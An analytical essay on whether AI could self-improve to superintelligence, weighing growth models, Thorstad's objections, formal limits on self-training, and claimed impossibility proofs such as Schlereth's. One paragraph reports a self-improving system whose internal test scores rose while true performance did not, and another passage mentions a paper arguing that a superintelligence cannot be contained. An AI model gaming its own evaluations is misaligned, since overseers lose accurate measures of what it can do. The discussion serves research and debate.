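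The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects, is evidence that AI progress won't stay limited to tasks a program can grade. No program can judge whether an animation is good enough for a client, yet the best score on the index rose from 2.5% to 41.3%. However, freelance clients describe what they want in a brief, while researchers often have to decide for themselves what is worth doing. Nobody has shown a similar rise in how well AI does that.

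### What existing systems prove

If a machine has performed a task, then machines can perform it, even if later attempts fail. Current systems handle informal language, which refutes Dreyfus's claim that digital computers can't. They have also shown that one system can be competent in many fields without engineers programming each skill separately. A failure is much weaker evidence that a task is impossible for machines. Agents completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects in 2025, but this doesn't show that machines can't do the rest.

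No existing system proves that a machine can do everything people can. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Bostrom compares using current AI to working with a brilliant, well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Unlike a human recruit, who gets better over months of work, a model keeps little of what it learns unless its developers train it further or give it notes. Solving this might take only a modest addition to existing systems, such as better memory, or it might take a method as different from today's as neural networks are from the programs of 1965. High scores on tasks that take a few hours or days don't show which is needed.

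Existing AI could still contribute to general AI even if general AI requires new methods. Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had some early success with mercury and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold. As he noted, physicists eventually made gold from lead, once they learned to alter the atomic nucleus. The alchemists' method was hopeless, but their furnaces, flasks and skill at distilling were useful to the first chemists.

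## Whether AI could improve itself to superintelligence

Existing AI could also contribute to superintelligence by helping to build its successors. I. J. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow once machines became better than people at designing machines. Researchers call the process behind it recursive self-improvement, because each AI is better than the last at improving AI.

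AI already does part of the work of improving AI. By May 2026, Claude was reportedly writing more than 80% of the new code at Anthropic (Chen, Wang and Qu, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, 2026). AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and tests programs, found faster ways to multiply matrices, the operation that makes up most of the arithmetic in training a neural network. People still choose most of the research questions. For an intelligence explosion, the cycle of AI improving AI would also have to keep speeding up.

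### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers divides Good's argument into three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If so, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If so, there will soon be AI far more intelligent than any human.

The second premise requires a method of making intelligence that people can improve to produce greater intelligence. Machine learning is such a method, because developers can train a program for longer or improve the way it learns. Having children doesn't meet the requirement, because getting better at reproduction doesn't make the children cleverer. Copying brains doesn't either, because a more accurate copy wouldn't be a better mind than the original.

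The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 49th generation is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first designer. If the gains instead halve each time, to 5%, 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. If they shrink more slowly, to 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, 2% and so on, there is no ceiling, but intelligence takes more than 600 generations to double.

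Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but he expects a 10% gain in ability to produce breakthroughs worth more than 10%. His example is Turing, who could design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. He also notes that returns only have to hold up for enough generations of AI to reach superintelligence.

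The argument for self-improvement doesn't depend on there being a single scale of intelligence. Programming ability could drive self-improvement if AI systems that are better at programming can write successors that are better still. Other abilities might not improve with it, so the result could be an AI that is superb at programming but no better than before at negotiating.

### Three kinds of growth

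A simple equation shows how much depends on the returns to intelligence. Let I be an AI's ability, starting at 1, and suppose that it improves at the rate

dI/dt = Iᵖ

The exponent p determines how much faster improvement becomes as ability rises. Doubling ability multiplies the speed of improvement by about 1.4 if p is one half, by 2 if p is 1, and by 4 if p is 2. The solutions are:

- p = ½: I = (1 + t/2)², which is polynomial growth.
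- p = 1: I = eᵗ, which is exponential growth.
- p = 2: I = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at time 1.

| Ability reached | Time if p = ½ | Time if p = 1 | Time if p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 18 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 61 | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,998 | 13.8 | 0.999999 |

The proportionality thesis corresponds to p = 1 if every generation takes the same time. If the machines also get faster, even proportional gains can grow without limit in a finite time. Suppose each generation needs two years of its own thinking time to design a successor that thinks twice as fast. The generations then take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years.

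Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, give the general condition. If ability always grows at a rate of at least aIᵖ, with a above zero and p above 1, it becomes infinite no later than

T = I₀^(1−p) / (a(p − 1))

where I₀ is the starting ability. If it grows no faster than aIᵖ, with a fixed and p at most 1, it never becomes infinite. The boundary is sharp. With a and I₀ both equal to 1, a p of 1.1 gives infinity at time 10, and a p of 1 never does.

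Bostrom's 2014 model of an intelligence explosion uses a p of 2. The speed of improvement is the effort that goes into improving AI divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. If AI does all the work, effort is proportional to its intelligence, I, so constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth. Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, which makes the speed proportional to I². Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports that intelligence in this model doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

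If the unit of time in the table is a year, the equation must stop being accurate before the year is over, because nothing physical can follow such a curve to the end. An AI with an ability of a million and a p of 2 would have to double its ability in about 16 seconds, but making a new chip takes months, signals take time to travel, and any machine has a finite supply of energy. Chalmers accepts this, but argues that growth could continue far beyond the human level before physical limits stopped it.

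### What would have to be measured

To estimate p, researchers would need to know how the speed of improvement changes as ability rises. If ability goes from 10 to 20 and the yearly gain goes from 3 to 6, p is 1. If the yearly gain goes from 3 to 12, p is 2. But AI companies also keep adding chips, staff and money, which can also speed up progress, so the estimate has to separate their contribution from the AI's.

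The value of p also depends on the scale, so the same AI can have very different values of p. Suppose an AI's yearly scores are 1, 2, 4 and 8. The gains are proportional to the score, so p is 1. Now add 100 points to every score, giving 101, 102, 104 and 108. The gain doubles from 1 to 2 when the score rises by only 1%, which implies a p of about 70. If we instead count how many times the original score has doubled, we get 0, 1, 2 and 3. The gains are then constant, so p is 0.

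This example shows that p depends on such choices, although Jafari and colleagues claim it doesn't. Their preferred scale measures how far a model's errors are above the lowest possible level. That scale has a maximum, so ability could never become infinite on it, however much AI improved. Chalmers acknowledges that rescaling can defeat the argument for an explosion. He therefore requires a scale that fits our ordinary judgements well enough that we would recognise a system with a high score as superintelligent.

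### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He denies that there is good reason to expect self-improving AI to quickly surpass it by a wide margin, and gives five reasons for doubt.

Thorstad's first argument is that the claim that growth will keep accelerating is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth usually slows. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and a little over 8 billion people are alive. This is a good reason not to assume that AI progress will keep accelerating, but Thorstad agrees that it doesn't make an intelligence explosion physically impossible.

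His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Moore's law continued from 1971 to 2014 only because chip companies vastly increased their research effort as the productivity of that research fell 18-fold.

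Thorstad rightly argues that AIs doing the research would face the same problem, because it comes from the subject, not from who studies it. But their numbers might grow fast enough to overcome it. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times in those years, so each doubling took roughly 15% more effort than the one before. If AIs did the research, and twice the chip capacity meant twice as much research, the available effort would double each time while the effort required rose by roughly 15%, so each doubling would take less time than the last.

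This also weakens Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom, who cites Moore's law as evidence that recalcitrance falls. Thorstad replies that it rose in the chip industry, where each doubling of transistors took more effort than the last. But Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit, and each doubling adds twice as many transistors as the one before. The effort per extra transistor fell enormously. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, the chip industry's record would imply a p of about 1.8, which is enough for an intelligence explosion.

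But intelligence probably isn't proportional to the number of transistors, which is another of Thorstad's objections. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a 2022 study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration.

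Part of this contrast comes from the scales. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score ten points for each one the opponent scores, and each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten. So when ratings grow steadily, the odds grow exponentially. But anyone who predicts an explosion has to say which measure will explode and why it matters, and Thorstad is right that they haven't done so convincingly.

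Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If AI did nine-tenths of a job instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would go only ten times faster. In AI research, the slow part may be experiments, which need a lot of computing power. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which Whitfill and Wu examined this using data from four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In one of their models, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, so better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion. In the other, which accounts for the size of the largest training runs, extra researchers add little without more computing power. The evidence therefore doesn't yet show whether limited computing power would prevent an explosion.

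Finally, Thorstad argues that physical constraints end rapid growth. Packing more transistors into a chip makes it harder to cool, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These are serious obstacles to better chips, but less serious obstacles to better algorithms. Because brains operate far below the physical limits on computation, growth could stop at those limits and still produce machines that think much faster than people.

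Thorstad also criticises Chalmers's use of Turing. One success at the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, doesn't show that returns will stay high over many generations. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but none designed what he did. Chalmers could avoid the second problem by stating the thesis in terms of design ability, but one example from the 1930s can't establish the thesis for machines that don't exist yet.

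### Training on one's own output

Hector Zenil, the senior researcher behind SuperARC, argues that some kinds of self-training lead nowhere. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, consider a model whose successor learns only to imitate its output. Let Q be the probabilities the old model gives to different texts, and R those of its successor. The average error in training is

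H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

where H(Q) is the unpredictability of the old model's text, which the successor can't change, and D(Q‖R) measures how far R is from Q. D is zero only if R equals Q, so the best possible successor is an exact copy.

Real training makes this worse because it uses a finite sample. Suppose a model writes "sofa" half the time and "couch" half the time, and each successor learns from 100 examples written by its predecessor. By chance, the first model might write "sofa" in 53 of its examples, and its successor would then write "sofa" 53% of the time. The chance that two randomly chosen examples use different words starts at 50% and falls, on average, to about 18% after 100 generations. Eventually one of the words disappears.

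Outside information can prevent this even if its share of the training data shrinks towards zero, as long as it doesn't shrink too quickly. An earlier version of the argument required a fixed share. If the share is a half, then a third, then a quarter and so on, all the original error is removed in the long run, but if it is a quarter, then a ninth, then a sixteenth and so on, half the original error remains.

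The argument assumes that only the model's own output determines what counts as better. That isn't true of AlphaZero, which generated its own games while the rules of Go determined who won, or of systems that test their programs by running them or their proofs with a proof checker. Zenil and colleagues exempt all of these from the argument. In their small experiment, programs searched for hidden rules that generated sequences. After 14 rounds, a program that trained on its own output found 2% of the rules. One that could check its guesses against randomly chosen outside evidence found 87.5%, and one that chose which evidence to check found all of them.

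The result is a good objection to the idea that a language model could become superintelligent by reading its own writing, but leading AI companies don't rely on that method. They may have more trouble in fields without a reliable outside check. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement works best where a proof checker or a running program can check the output, and worst where a model evaluates itself.

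### Tests, self-descriptions and computational classes

Outside checks also have limits. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no automatic test that always finishes can accept every real improvement to an AI and reject everything else. The proof resembles the one for the halting problem. If such a test existed, someone could write a new version of the AI that runs the test on itself, then performs badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it, so the test would be wrong either way. The result also holds for tests that use randomness, even if they are allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

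The test in this theorem has to handle every possible program, including those written to defeat it, which is far more than self-improvement requires. A test can be useful even if it rejects some improvements. For example, a developer could accept a new program only if it solves a given problem within an hour. This test would reject a program that needed two hours, but it would never accept one that failed to solve the problem.

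A more practical problem is that passing a limited test guarantees only that a change improves the AI's score on that test. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes that each raise the test score but lower the AI's true performance. Developers face the same danger whenever they rely on benchmarks. Chen and colleagues report that a system called A-Evolve-Training had this problem while improving a language model for several weeks without human help. Scores on the system's own test reached record highs while an outside score stayed the same. The system detected the mismatch and began to treat high scores on its own test as evidence against a change. It finished eighth of about 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86, while the best human entry scored 0.87. People had chosen its goal and the range of changes it could try.

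A different proposed requirement is self-knowledge. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) suggests that a language model has to be able to simulate its own workings before it can keep improving itself. This draws on the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain complexity can only build simpler machines, while those above it can build more complex ones. The paper finds no evidence that current models can fully simulate their own workings. It also cites evidence that models revising their answers without outside feedback stop improving after a few rounds and often get worse.

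But an AI agent could improve a language model without simulating all of it. Like a human engineer, it could change a copy of the model, test the copy and keep the change if it helped. Evolution improved brains for hundreds of millions of years without any description of how they worked.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) proves that a program can't rewrite itself into a higher computational class. A program's class contains every yes-or-no problem that some program could solve using the same sources of information, given unlimited time and memory. A single Turing machine with access to those sources can simulate the whole process, including every change the program makes to itself and to its way of making changes. So a program can't gain the ability to solve the halting problem by rewriting itself.

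Lu assumes that an algorithm determines each change and that the answers must be exact. An AI that rewrites its own code without outside help fits the first assumption well. Lu counts information from experiments and conversations separately, and it would raise the AI's class only if it included answers that no program could compute. Staying in the same class is hardly a restriction, because a laptop with enough memory is in the same class as the fastest supercomputer. Replacing a method that takes 40 trillion years with one that takes ten millionths of a second doesn't change the class. Lu says explicitly that the theorem does not limit practical improvement.

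### Superintelligence without an explosion

Machines could far exceed human intelligence even without an intelligence explosion. If p is one half, the percentage gain shrinks every year, but ability eventually passes any given level. Thorstad calculates that growth of 2% a year would take almost 350 years to multiply intelligence by a thousand. That is far too slow for an explosion, but the claim that machines could exceed human intelligence doesn't depend on how soon they do.

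Self-improvement isn't necessary for superintelligence either. Human engineers, not the programs themselves, improved chess programs over several decades. Thorstad cites the steady gains in the programs' ratings as evidence against an intelligence explosion, but those gains still took them past the world champion. Chen and colleagues note that none of the formal limits on self-improvement restricts what AI could achieve while people keep choosing the goals.

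Slow progress makes the claim that AI can reach superintelligence depend more on human persistence. If each advance costs more than the last and AI can't make up the difference, people will have to keep paying more, and they might stop before they reach superintelligence. Stopping because of the expense would not show that machines are incapable of it.

To refute the claim that AI could exceed the human level, a sceptic would have to show that progress has a ceiling near that level, as it would if each gain were half the size of the last. Thorstad's evidence about drugs, crops and chips shows that progress takes more and more research effort, but not that it stops. Chip capacity, for example, kept doubling even as research productivity fell by a factor of 18.

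## Who has to prove what, and proofs that cannot be checked

Thorstad argues that people who predict an intelligence explosion must provide extraordinary evidence. People who say that superintelligence is impossible must provide evidence too, but believers and sceptics both often write as if only the other side had anything to prove.

### Belief and policy

The burden of proof is the duty to support a claim. When the question is what to believe, it falls on whoever makes the claim. "Superintelligence is possible" and "superintelligence is impossible" are both claims, while someone who says "I don't know" has nothing to prove. If an argument for either claim fails, the claim may still be true.

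Policy is different because people often have to act before a claim has been proved, so they have to weigh how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million. It is worth taking if the chance of the loss is more than 1%, so the claim that the loss will happen would justify the precaution even if it had only a 2% chance of being true.

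Courts also adjust the standard of proof to the stakes. A criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt to send someone to prison, but a civil court usually needs only to find that a claim is more likely than not. So the same evidence can be too weak to convict a defendant but strong enough to make them pay damages. Similarly, a government can sensibly prepare for superintelligence without believing that anyone will build it, and an investor who hasn't ruled it out can still refuse to bet on it.

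### What each claim needs

Supporting the claim that something is possible in principle requires a plausible account of how it could happen and no known law that forbids it. The lack of a known barrier is weak evidence by itself. For about 2,000 years, nobody knew of a reason why a compass and an unmarked ruler couldn't be used to divide every angle into three equal parts, but in 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no method could do it. The emulation argument is stronger than the lack of a known barrier because it describes a route, which is to copy the working parts of something that already exists.

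Showing that something is impossible in practice takes both a theorem and true premises about the world. Wantzel's theorem that some angles can't be trisected assumes an unmarked ruler. Archimedes knew how to trisect any angle with a ruler that has two marks on it, so the theorem doesn't show that a carpenter can't do it. The case against perpetual motion is strong because its main premise, that energy is conserved, has survived every test. A proof that AGI is impossible would need a similarly secure premise about what machines can't do, or about what brains can do that machines can't.

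Critics who reject the conclusion of a complete, published argument should say which step is wrong. They can't do this with a proof they can't read. Van Rooij and colleagues published the whole proof of their Ingenia theorem, so Guerzhoy could find where D changes meaning.

### Four kinds of uncheckable proof

Some proofs cannot be checked because their authors withhold them. In about 1637, Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that he had a marvellous proof of what is now called his last theorem, but that the margin was too small to hold it. Nobody has found this proof. Fermat was right that the theorem is true, but Wiles proved it using twentieth-century mathematics, and most mathematicians think Fermat was mistaken about having a proof.

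There seems to be no documented case of anyone withholding a proof about whether superintelligence is possible. Someone might have a good reason to withhold one, for instance if it revealed how to build something dangerous, but they could still show it to a few experts whom both sides trust. They could also use a "zero-knowledge proof", a cryptographic method that in principle lets someone demonstrate that they have a valid formal proof without revealing its steps.

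Other authors publish their proofs but write them in private terminology. In 2012 the mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki released more than 500 pages that he said proved the abc conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. He had invented so many concepts that few number theorists could follow the argument. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix said that a crucial step failed. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood it, and readers who haven't learned his terminology can't easily tell who is right.

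A third kind of proof is only a sketch. In *Artificial, But Not Intelligent*, Keller says the argument against AGI sketches a proof "very loosely and informally" and refers readers elsewhere for a rigorous version. A sketch is fine if experts can fill in the missing steps, but here those steps include the important one, from the theorem that every algorithm misses some pattern to the conclusion that machines can't match people.

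Finally, a proof can be complete and readable but rest on premises that nobody can test. Suppose someone argues that intelligence requires an undetectable ingredient that only living things have, so no machine can be intelligent. The conclusion follows, but no observation could show whether the premises are true. Publishing more details would help readers check a withheld proof or a sketch, but it would not help here.

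An impossibility argument about superintelligence can avoid all four problems. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that the fundamental limits of computing make total containment of a superintelligence impossible. It addresses whether a superintelligence could be controlled, not whether one could exist. It states its assumptions openly, including that a superintelligence would contain a program that includes all other programs. Readers can therefore dispute that assumption as too strong, or object that imperfect containment would be good enough.

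### How much an unseen proof should count

An announcement that someone has a proof is usually weak evidence, but it is still evidence, even if nobody else can see the proof. The computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger collected more than 100 claimed solutions to the question of whether P equals NP. Some claimed to prove that it does and others that it doesn't, so many must be wrong whatever the answer is.

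Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that superintelligence is impossible in principle. A respected mathematician then announces a proof that it is, but won't show it to anyone. You judge that such an announcement is four times as likely if superintelligence really is impossible as it is if superintelligence is possible. The odds were 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Multiplying them by four gives 4 to 19, which is a probability of

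4 / (4 + 19) ≈ 17%

So the announcement is some evidence for the claim, but the mathematician is still probably wrong. If ten newspapers report it, the probability that the mathematician is right should stay at 17%, because they are all repeating one person's claim. A second mathematician who reached the same conclusion independently would raise it to about 46%.

Refusing to share the proof may also be evidence against the claim. If a long refusal is five times as likely when the claim is false, the probability that the claim is true falls from 17% to about 4%. If the mathematician publishes the proof and someone finds a fatal mistake, the probability should return to about 5%, not to zero, because people also produce bad proofs of true statements.

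An increase from 5% to 17% in the probability that superintelligence is impossible would rarely change policy. A government that was preparing for superintelligence because it had a 95% chance of being possible would have nearly as much reason to prepare at 83%.

### The dispute over Forrest Landry's reasoning

A long online forum exchange about the philosopher Forrest Landry's argument shows how hard it can be to agree on who must make an argument readable. Landry argues that AGI could not remain safe for humans and would eventually lead to their extinction. He assumes that AGI can exist, which is a separate question.

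A colleague of Landry's had spent months studying the argument and had tried to write seven summaries, each of which needed a lot of individual explanation. An AI safety researcher followed a link to one of Landry's essays. The essay referred to "our proof", compared the technique to Galois theory (the branch of algebra that shows why some equations have no general formula) and said it was possible to know with 100% certainty that something was 100% impossible. The researcher, who knew Galois theory, found neither a mathematical argument nor a link to one. He thought most scientists would regard the essay as crankery, and that calling such an argument a proof was a warning sign.

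Landry's colleague replied that the researcher had judged years of work by a light reading of one overview. The colleague argued that original work can look strange at first, and that a bare summary of Gödel's theorem might have met the same response. The colleague also saw a double standard, because readers had accepted without proof the researcher's statement that it "feels" as if it should be possible to avoid serious misalignment. The colleague added that since the technology could kill everyone, its developers should have to show that it is safe.

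Another critic tried to read the work underlying the argument, a 517-page book of metaphysics that uses words such as "proof", "theorem" and "axiom" in unusual senses. This critic thought that anyone who wants to demonstrate a scientific fact has to communicate it clearly and in a standard way. Otherwise, an author could answer every objection by claiming to have been misunderstood.

The critics were right about readability, because nobody has time to learn a new vocabulary for every surprising claim, and only the author already knows it. The comparison with Gödel supports the critics, since he published a full proof in notation that logicians already used. John von Neumann grasped the idea from a remark Gödel made at a conference in 1930, and within weeks he had worked out the second incompleteness theorem independently.

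However, an unreadable argument may still be correct. A quick look at an essay can justify not reading further, but it can't justify much confidence that the conclusion is false. Landry's colleague was also right that "it should be possible" is a claim that needs support. The demand that developers show their technology is safe is about policy, and it can be reasonable whether or not Landry has proved anything.

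The two sides ended up closer than they began. The colleague agreed that it was unreasonable to insist that busy researchers learn Landry's whole framework, and had replaced the word "proof" with "formal reasoning". Landry had started working on a model in ordinary mathematical notation with Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the brain emulation study. The second critic expected the model to be sound, but thought its premises would probably be too strong to establish much about real AI.

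### The Infinite Choice Barrier

The "Infinite Choice Barrier" is an argument about whether AGI can exist, and it uses familiar mathematics. Max Schlereth announced it in May 2025, as mmschlereth, in *The Infinite Choice Barrier*, and said that AGI was "provably impossible". In outline, Schlereth (2025) argues:

1. An AGI is an algorithm that performs every cognitive task at least as well as a human.
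2. Let π be any algorithm that gives an answer to every problem x in an infinite set X, and let Φ(x) be the best possible answer to x.
3. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether all of π's answers are within some margin ε of the best.
4. So for every ε > 0, there is a problem on which π's answer falls short of the best by at least ε.
5. So AGI is impossible.

The definition in the first step is reasonable. In the second step, Schlereth also assumes that no algorithm can list all the problems in X. This assumption is unusual, but such sets exist.

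The third step is correct if "decide" means deciding for every possible algorithm π, but the fourth step does not follow. Rice's theorem is about whether anyone can test for a property in general, not whether any program has it. For example, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program squares its input. By Schlereth's reasoning, it would follow that no program can square a number, but it is easy to write one that does.

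The fourth step is also false as it stands. Suppose every program has a number, and X is the set of numbers belonging to programs that never stop. No algorithm can list X, but a program can correctly tell whether each number in X is odd or even by looking at its last digit, so it never falls short of the best answer. And on questions with only right and wrong answers, where a mistake counts as an error of 1, no algorithm can be wrong by 2, although under the theorem every algorithm sometimes is.

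Schlereth could repair the theorem by considering only problems whose best answers are uncomputable, such as the halting problem. Every algorithm gets some of those wrong, as Turing showed in 1936. But the fifth step would still not follow, because the definition of AGI requires only human-level answers. Suppose that on some kind of decision, people's choices fall short of the best by 0.3 on average and a machine's by 0.2. If ε is 0.1, the machine fails Schlereth's test even though it does better than people.

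Readers raised this objection in *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)*, an online discussion of another of Schlereth's papers. One pointed out that AGI does not have to find the best answer to every problem. Another wrote that people have never shown that they can make nearly optimal decisions on infinitely many tasks, since they only do finitely many. To prove that AGI is impossible, Schlereth would have to replace Φ(x) with the answer a good human would give and then show that no algorithm can match it, which Penrose tried and failed to do.

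### Symbols and relative time

Schlereth has two further arguments for the barrier. The first is that an algorithm works with a finite set of symbols and can't invent a concept outside them, so an AI that knew only Newton's physics could never arrive at Einstein's idea that time is relative.

But a finite set of symbols can express an unlimited number of concepts, because people can combine the symbols in new ways. Einstein's result is an example. If a clock moves past you at speed v while your own clock measures a time t, the moving clock advances by

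t′ = t√(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. At 60% of the speed of light, the moving clock advances eight seconds while yours advances ten. Newton would have found the formula astonishing, but he knew what a square root was. Einstein explained what he meant by the time of a distant event using clocks, light signals and ordinary German.

Schlereth also argues that an algorithm can't adopt rules it didn't start with. Yet a computer processor with a fixed set of basic instructions can follow the rules of chess and then those of a new tax law. Finding good new rules can be very hard, but a fixed set of basic rules doesn't prevent it.

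Schlereth, posting as ICBTheory, said in *AGI is Mathematically Impossible 2* that human logic couldn't find a path from Newton to Einstein either. On this view, people manage such leaps because they have abilities beyond rational inference. When a reader asked why the proof didn't apply to humans too, Schlereth answered that physical laws "obviously allow more than algorithmic cognition". That may be true, but it is the main thing a proof would have to establish. Einstein's success shows that a human brain could discover relativity, but it doesn't show that the brain did something no algorithm could do.

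The paper also describes an AI that tries to answer a delicate personal question and never finishes, because every consideration leads to more considerations. A reader pointed out that ChatGPT does give an answer, and Schlereth replied that the example was "stylized". The example also does not fit the theorem, which assumes that the algorithm π *always* gives an answer.

### Infinite averages and finite entropy

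Schlereth's other argument is statistical. In some situations, such as the success of new companies, extreme results are so large that they dominate the average. Schlereth describes these situations with the formula p(x) ∼ x^(−α), where α is at most 1, which makes the average infinite. Entropy measures uncertainty, roughly as the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out the result. Schlereth concludes that the entropy is infinite too, and that learning therefore can't converge.

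Taken literally, the formula does not describe probabilities, since they have to add up to 1 and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on grows without limit. Schlereth probably means a Pareto distribution, in which x^(−α) is the probability that a result is larger than x, for x of at least 1. The average is indeed infinite when α is 1 or less. But the entropy of a Pareto distribution that starts at 1 is

1 + 1/α − ln α

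which is finite for every α above zero. (This version of entropy uses natural logarithms and applies to continuous quantities.) When α is 1, it equals 2, or about 2.9 bits.

In a whole-number version, suppose a company's value in millions is n with probability 1/(n(n + 1)), so it is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/6, and so on. The average value is infinite, but the entropy is about 3 bits, so someone who chooses yes-or-no questions well would need fewer than four on average to find out a company's value.

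A program can also learn from a Pareto distribution with α equal to 1. Given enough examples, it would find that half of the values are below 2. From 10,000 examples, a standard method would typically estimate α to within about 0.01. The program could not estimate the average, because the distribution has no finite average, but people can't either.

Some distributions do have infinite entropy, so Schlereth could choose one of those, but would still have to show that important human problems follow it and that people can cope with them when machines can't. In reply to a similar objection, ICBTheory said that the paper extends entropy to situations where the set of symbols is unstable. This extension would need a new definition of entropy and a new theorem, because an infinite average is not enough.

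### Von Neumann's theorem

Schlereth's argument contains invalid steps, but an impossibility proof can mislead even when every step is valid. The classic example is a theorem von Neumann published in 1932.

Quantum mechanics normally predicts only the probabilities of different results. Some physicists hoped to find "hidden variables", unknown properties of particles that determine each result in advance. Von Neumann seemed to have proved that they could not exist. According to *Schrödinger's unpublished hidden-variable model in the 1944-45 debate* (2026), the search for them then essentially stopped for more than a decade, partly because of his enormous authority.

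In quantum mechanics, if one quantity is the sum of two others, its average is the sum of their averages. Von Neumann's theorem depends on the premise that this would also be true of particles whose hidden variables fixed every result.

An electron's spin shows what goes wrong. Measuring the spin along a direction x always gives +1 or −1, and so does measuring it along a direction y at right angles to x. Physicists measure the sum of the two quantities with a third experiment, in which the magnet points halfway between x and y. The result is always +1.414 or −1.414. Suppose the electrons are in a state that always gives +1.414. Measurements along x then average 0.707, as do measurements along y, so the averages add up:

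0.707 + 0.707 = 1.414

The results for a single electron can't add up in this way. If hidden variables fix its x and y values in advance, each is +1 or −1, so their sum is 2, 0 or −2, never 1.414. So if the premise applies to single electrons, hidden variables are impossible, as von Neumann deduced.

But the premise has to hold only for averages, not for single electrons. Bell (1966), in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, pointed out that the three measurements need three different positions of the magnet, so there is no reason why their results should add up for any one particle. He also constructed a simple hidden-variable model that gives all the right averages. In a simplified version, each electron carries a hidden number between 0 and 1 that decides every result. An electron in the state above gives +1 along x if its number is below 0.854 and −1 otherwise. It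 does the same along y, and the experiment for the sum always gives +1.414. The averages are exactly those of quantum mechanics.

The philosopher Grete Hermann had published much the same criticism in 1935, but hardly anyone noticed. The 2026 history quotes a suggestion that this was partly because she was "young, a woman and an outsider". The physicist David Bohm published a complete hidden-variable theory in 1952, but physicists widely recognised the problem with von Neumann's argument only after Bell's paper.

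Historians still disagree about how much von Neumann claimed. Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, argues that he ruled out only hidden variables that fit the mathematical structure of quantum mechanics, and that Hermann and Bell misread him. On this view, the rule about sums is part of what "sum" means for quantities that nobody can measure together, so it can't be a mistaken assumption. *Hidden Variables* (2024) also defends von Neumann's analysis. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, reply that another of his assumptions already defines the sum, which makes the rule a real restriction. They also quote his conclusion that quantum mechanics "would have to be objectively false" for a hidden-variable description to be possible.

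Mermin and Schack seem right about that sentence, because Bell's model leaves the predictions of quantum mechanics unchanged. Dieks is right that von Neumann was more careful elsewhere in the book. If Dieks is right about the rest, it was the readers who went too far, by thinking the theorem excluded every kind of hidden variable.

Some authors make a similar mistake about AI when they assume that every intelligent machine must meet a requirement that makes the mathematics work, such as learning from any data at all. *Provability of Consistency* (2026), which disputes the usual view of what Gödel's second theorem rules out, uses von Neumann's theorem to warn against this kind of mistake in logic.

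In 1964 Bell proved that hidden variables can't reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics if measurements on distant particles can't influence each other. His theorem rules out a smaller class of theories than von Neumann's seemed to, but physicists can tell which theories it rules out, and experiments have repeatedly confirmed the quantum predictions that those theories can't reproduce.

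### What proof checkers can settle

Authors can remove doubt about their reasoning by writing their proof in Lean or another language that a computer can check. The author states the definitions, axioms and theorem, then gives the proof. Other software may help to write it, but a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. Readers then have to trust the kernel instead of the author's reasoning.

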